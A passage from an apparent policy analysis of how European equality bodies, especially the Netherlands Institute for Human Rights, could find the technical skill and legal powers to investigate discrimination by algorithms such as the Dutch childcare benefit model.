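Few equality bodies could handle many cases like this. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights receives a large number of calls and messages but issues only about 150 rulings a year, according to the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Zelfstandige bestuursorganen* (2025). This letter from the interior minister summarises an evaluation by the consultancy KWINK Groep, which found that the Institute persistently missed its target times for rulings between 2017 and 2022. The evaluation also found high staff turnover,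 which makes an organisation that depends on expert knowledge vulnerable. The 70 requests for rulings about childcare benefit would have made up almost half of a normal year's rulings.

The evaluators did not attribute this to a lack of money. They judged the budget sufficient for the period, and the Institute never overspent. They recommended sorting incoming complaints more strictly, setting clearer priorities, and doing more to keep staff. They also thought the Institute could use other instruments more strategically when the same subject kept recurring in its rulings. That advice fits algorithms well, because an own-initiative investigation can cover a system that might otherwise produce hundreds of separate complaints.

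The rulings have some effect. The other party took measures in more than three quarters of the cases where the Institute found discrimination. The evaluation took over two years, partly because a separate committee was investigating a report of suspected wrongdoing inside the Institute.

The Institute worries that the government will give it new tasks without the money for them. It will probably face this problem soon, because the planned extension of equality law to all government decisions would add to its caseload. The minister has promised agreements between the ministries on how to assign new tasks and funding.

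Other countries' bodies may be worse off, but the Commission will not collect comparable figures on their budgets and staff until 2031. Equinet's *Standards for Equality Bodies* reports that some lack the resources for basic tasks such as surveys. Auditing a model is much harder than running a survey, so a body that can't pay for a survey is unlikely to employ a data scientist. According to the same report, about a third of member states still have gaps in the grounds of discrimination or areas of life they protect. The bodies' structure, mandate and powers also vary significantly, according to a draft resolution for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly (PACE, 2026).

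Britain is outside the EU, so neither the directives nor Article 77 applies to its equality body. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) drew on more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings, with regulators among the witnesses. The committee of MPs and peers concluded in September that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but nobody coordinates their work, so some people will get no redress. It also criticised technology companies for passing legal responsibility to the organisations that buy their systems. It called for an AI law and a new regulator.

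The British record supports the complaint about coordination, since no regulator is known to have followed up the auditors' 2023 warning about the benefits department's fraud model. A new regulator could act on such warnings, but it would compete with existing regulators for the same few technical experts and need several years to hire them. In the meantime, a formal agreement on who follows up auditors' warnings would cost much less.

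### Where technical skill could come from

Each equality body could employ its own analysts, who would know discrimination law, could help caseworkers write precise requests and would work only for the body. But there may not be enough work to fill even one post. If five of 150 rulings a year involved an algorithm and each took an analyst six weeks, that would make only 30 weeks of work. A body with one analyst would also lose all its technical expertise if that person left, which the Dutch turnover figures suggest would happen often.

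An analyst could still use the remaining weeks to pick a welfare or hiring system at random and ask for its results by group. This may be the strongest argument for an in-house post, because a shared unit that works on request would probably not do this unless asked.

France has a government centre of expertise on digital platforms, PEReN, whose data scientists work for several regulators. A shared unit like this can employ enough people to keep working when one resigns, and each regulator pays only for the help it needs. But equality bodies would have to wait their turn alongside larger regulators. The experts would also have a conflict of interest if they worked for the government and the suspected system belonged to a ministry. The 2024 directives require equality bodies to be free from outside influence, so a body that borrows government staff would at least need a written guarantee that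 those staff take instructions only from it.

Data protection authorities are a third possible source. They know how to inspect databases and can issue binding orders, which most equality bodies cannot. The 2024 directives require states to let equality bodies cooperate with other public bodies, and the preamble names data protection authorities among them. The Dutch authority benefited from such cooperation in the childcare affair, when it used documents that the National Ombudsman had obtained.

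Equality bodies and data protection authorities look for different things, and a data protection finding may not include the comparison between groups that victims of discrimination need. In Finland, the two bodies dealt with the same lender one after the other, and a joint inquiry could have saved time.

Each equality body could sensibly employ one or two analysts who know what to ask for, and use a shared unit or data protection authority for large inspections. The market surveillance authority can add a test when the case concerns a high-risk system. An equality body without an analyst would have trouble using this outside help, since it could not judge whether a test answered the legal question.

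### Whether ordinary powers are enough

There is a good argument that rights institutions need no new powers. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights carried out its childcare study under its 2011 Act, without the model's code and using statistics that any social science graduate learns, although it waited about five months for each set of data. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties reports that the Institute reviewed its Act and found its mandate and powers adequate. In Australia, parliament responded to the Ombudsman's failure over Robodebt by requiring officials to assist investigators, although the office had never used the compulsory notices it already had.

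Ordinary powers also reach further than Article 77. They cover fixed-rule software that may not count as AI, and they let an equality body request data on outcomes, such as whom an agency checked and whom it rejected. A body that relied only on the maker's documents would learn what the maker had measured in advance but not what happened afterwards, which the people harmed need to know.

The opposing argument starts with records that nobody kept, such as those from the early training of the Dutch childcare model. A power to demand documents cannot recover these records, but the AI Act would at least have required the tax office to keep them.

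Ordinary powers are also weak against suppliers, as the confidential study in the Dutch exam software case illustrates. An employer that buys a hiring tool may have no test data to hand over. A national equality body may have no authority over a foreign maker, whereas the market surveillance authority can demand the maker's documents and ultimately take its product off the market. The argument that existing powers are enough does not apply in countries where the equality body has never had a right to documents.

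Each argument is right about some cases. The evidence favours the first for welfare agencies, which hold their own records and must answer to national institutions. For software that thousands of private employers buy from a few companies, the new duties could provide evidence that nobody can get now, but only for tools put on the market or substantially changed after the deadline.

An equality body with a right to documents can help the woman in the example above without waiting until December 2027. It can ask the employer, which has the CVs and outcomes, for a table of last year's applicants by sex, career break and result. In her case, that table would be enough to raise the presumption of discrimination.
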